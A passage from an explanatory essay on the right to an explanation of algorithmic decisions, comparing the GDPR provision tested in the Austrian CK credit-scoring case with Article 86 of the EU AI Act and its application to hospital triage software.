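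This would be much harder to enforce than to state. CK had reason to be suspicious because Dun & Bradstreet's information contradicted the result. If the company had invented a plausible reason, such as moving house too often, she would probably have believed it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. Patients at Westside would need something similar, because the explanation alone would give them no reason for suspicion.

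The regulation's right also applies only to fully automated decisions, so a hospital could argue that it doesn't apply because a nurse makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. It covers decisions that an organization bases on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists emergency triage and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

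Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to rely on it yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify systems such as triage software as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A patient could argue that the right already exists, while a hospital could argue that no triage system officially counts as high-risk before then.

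A false reason should fail under Article 86 too, since a factor that made no difference can hardly be a main element of the decision. But the article doesn't contain the Court's phrase about the procedure actually applied, and it covers the organization's decision as well as the software's part in it. Suppose a nurse at Southside sees that the software has put the man first, looks at his blood pressure and agrees. The hospital could truthfully tell the woman that software suggested the order and a nurse confirmed it because of the man's blood pressure. She might reasonably call that explanation clear, even though it wouldn't mention the desk.
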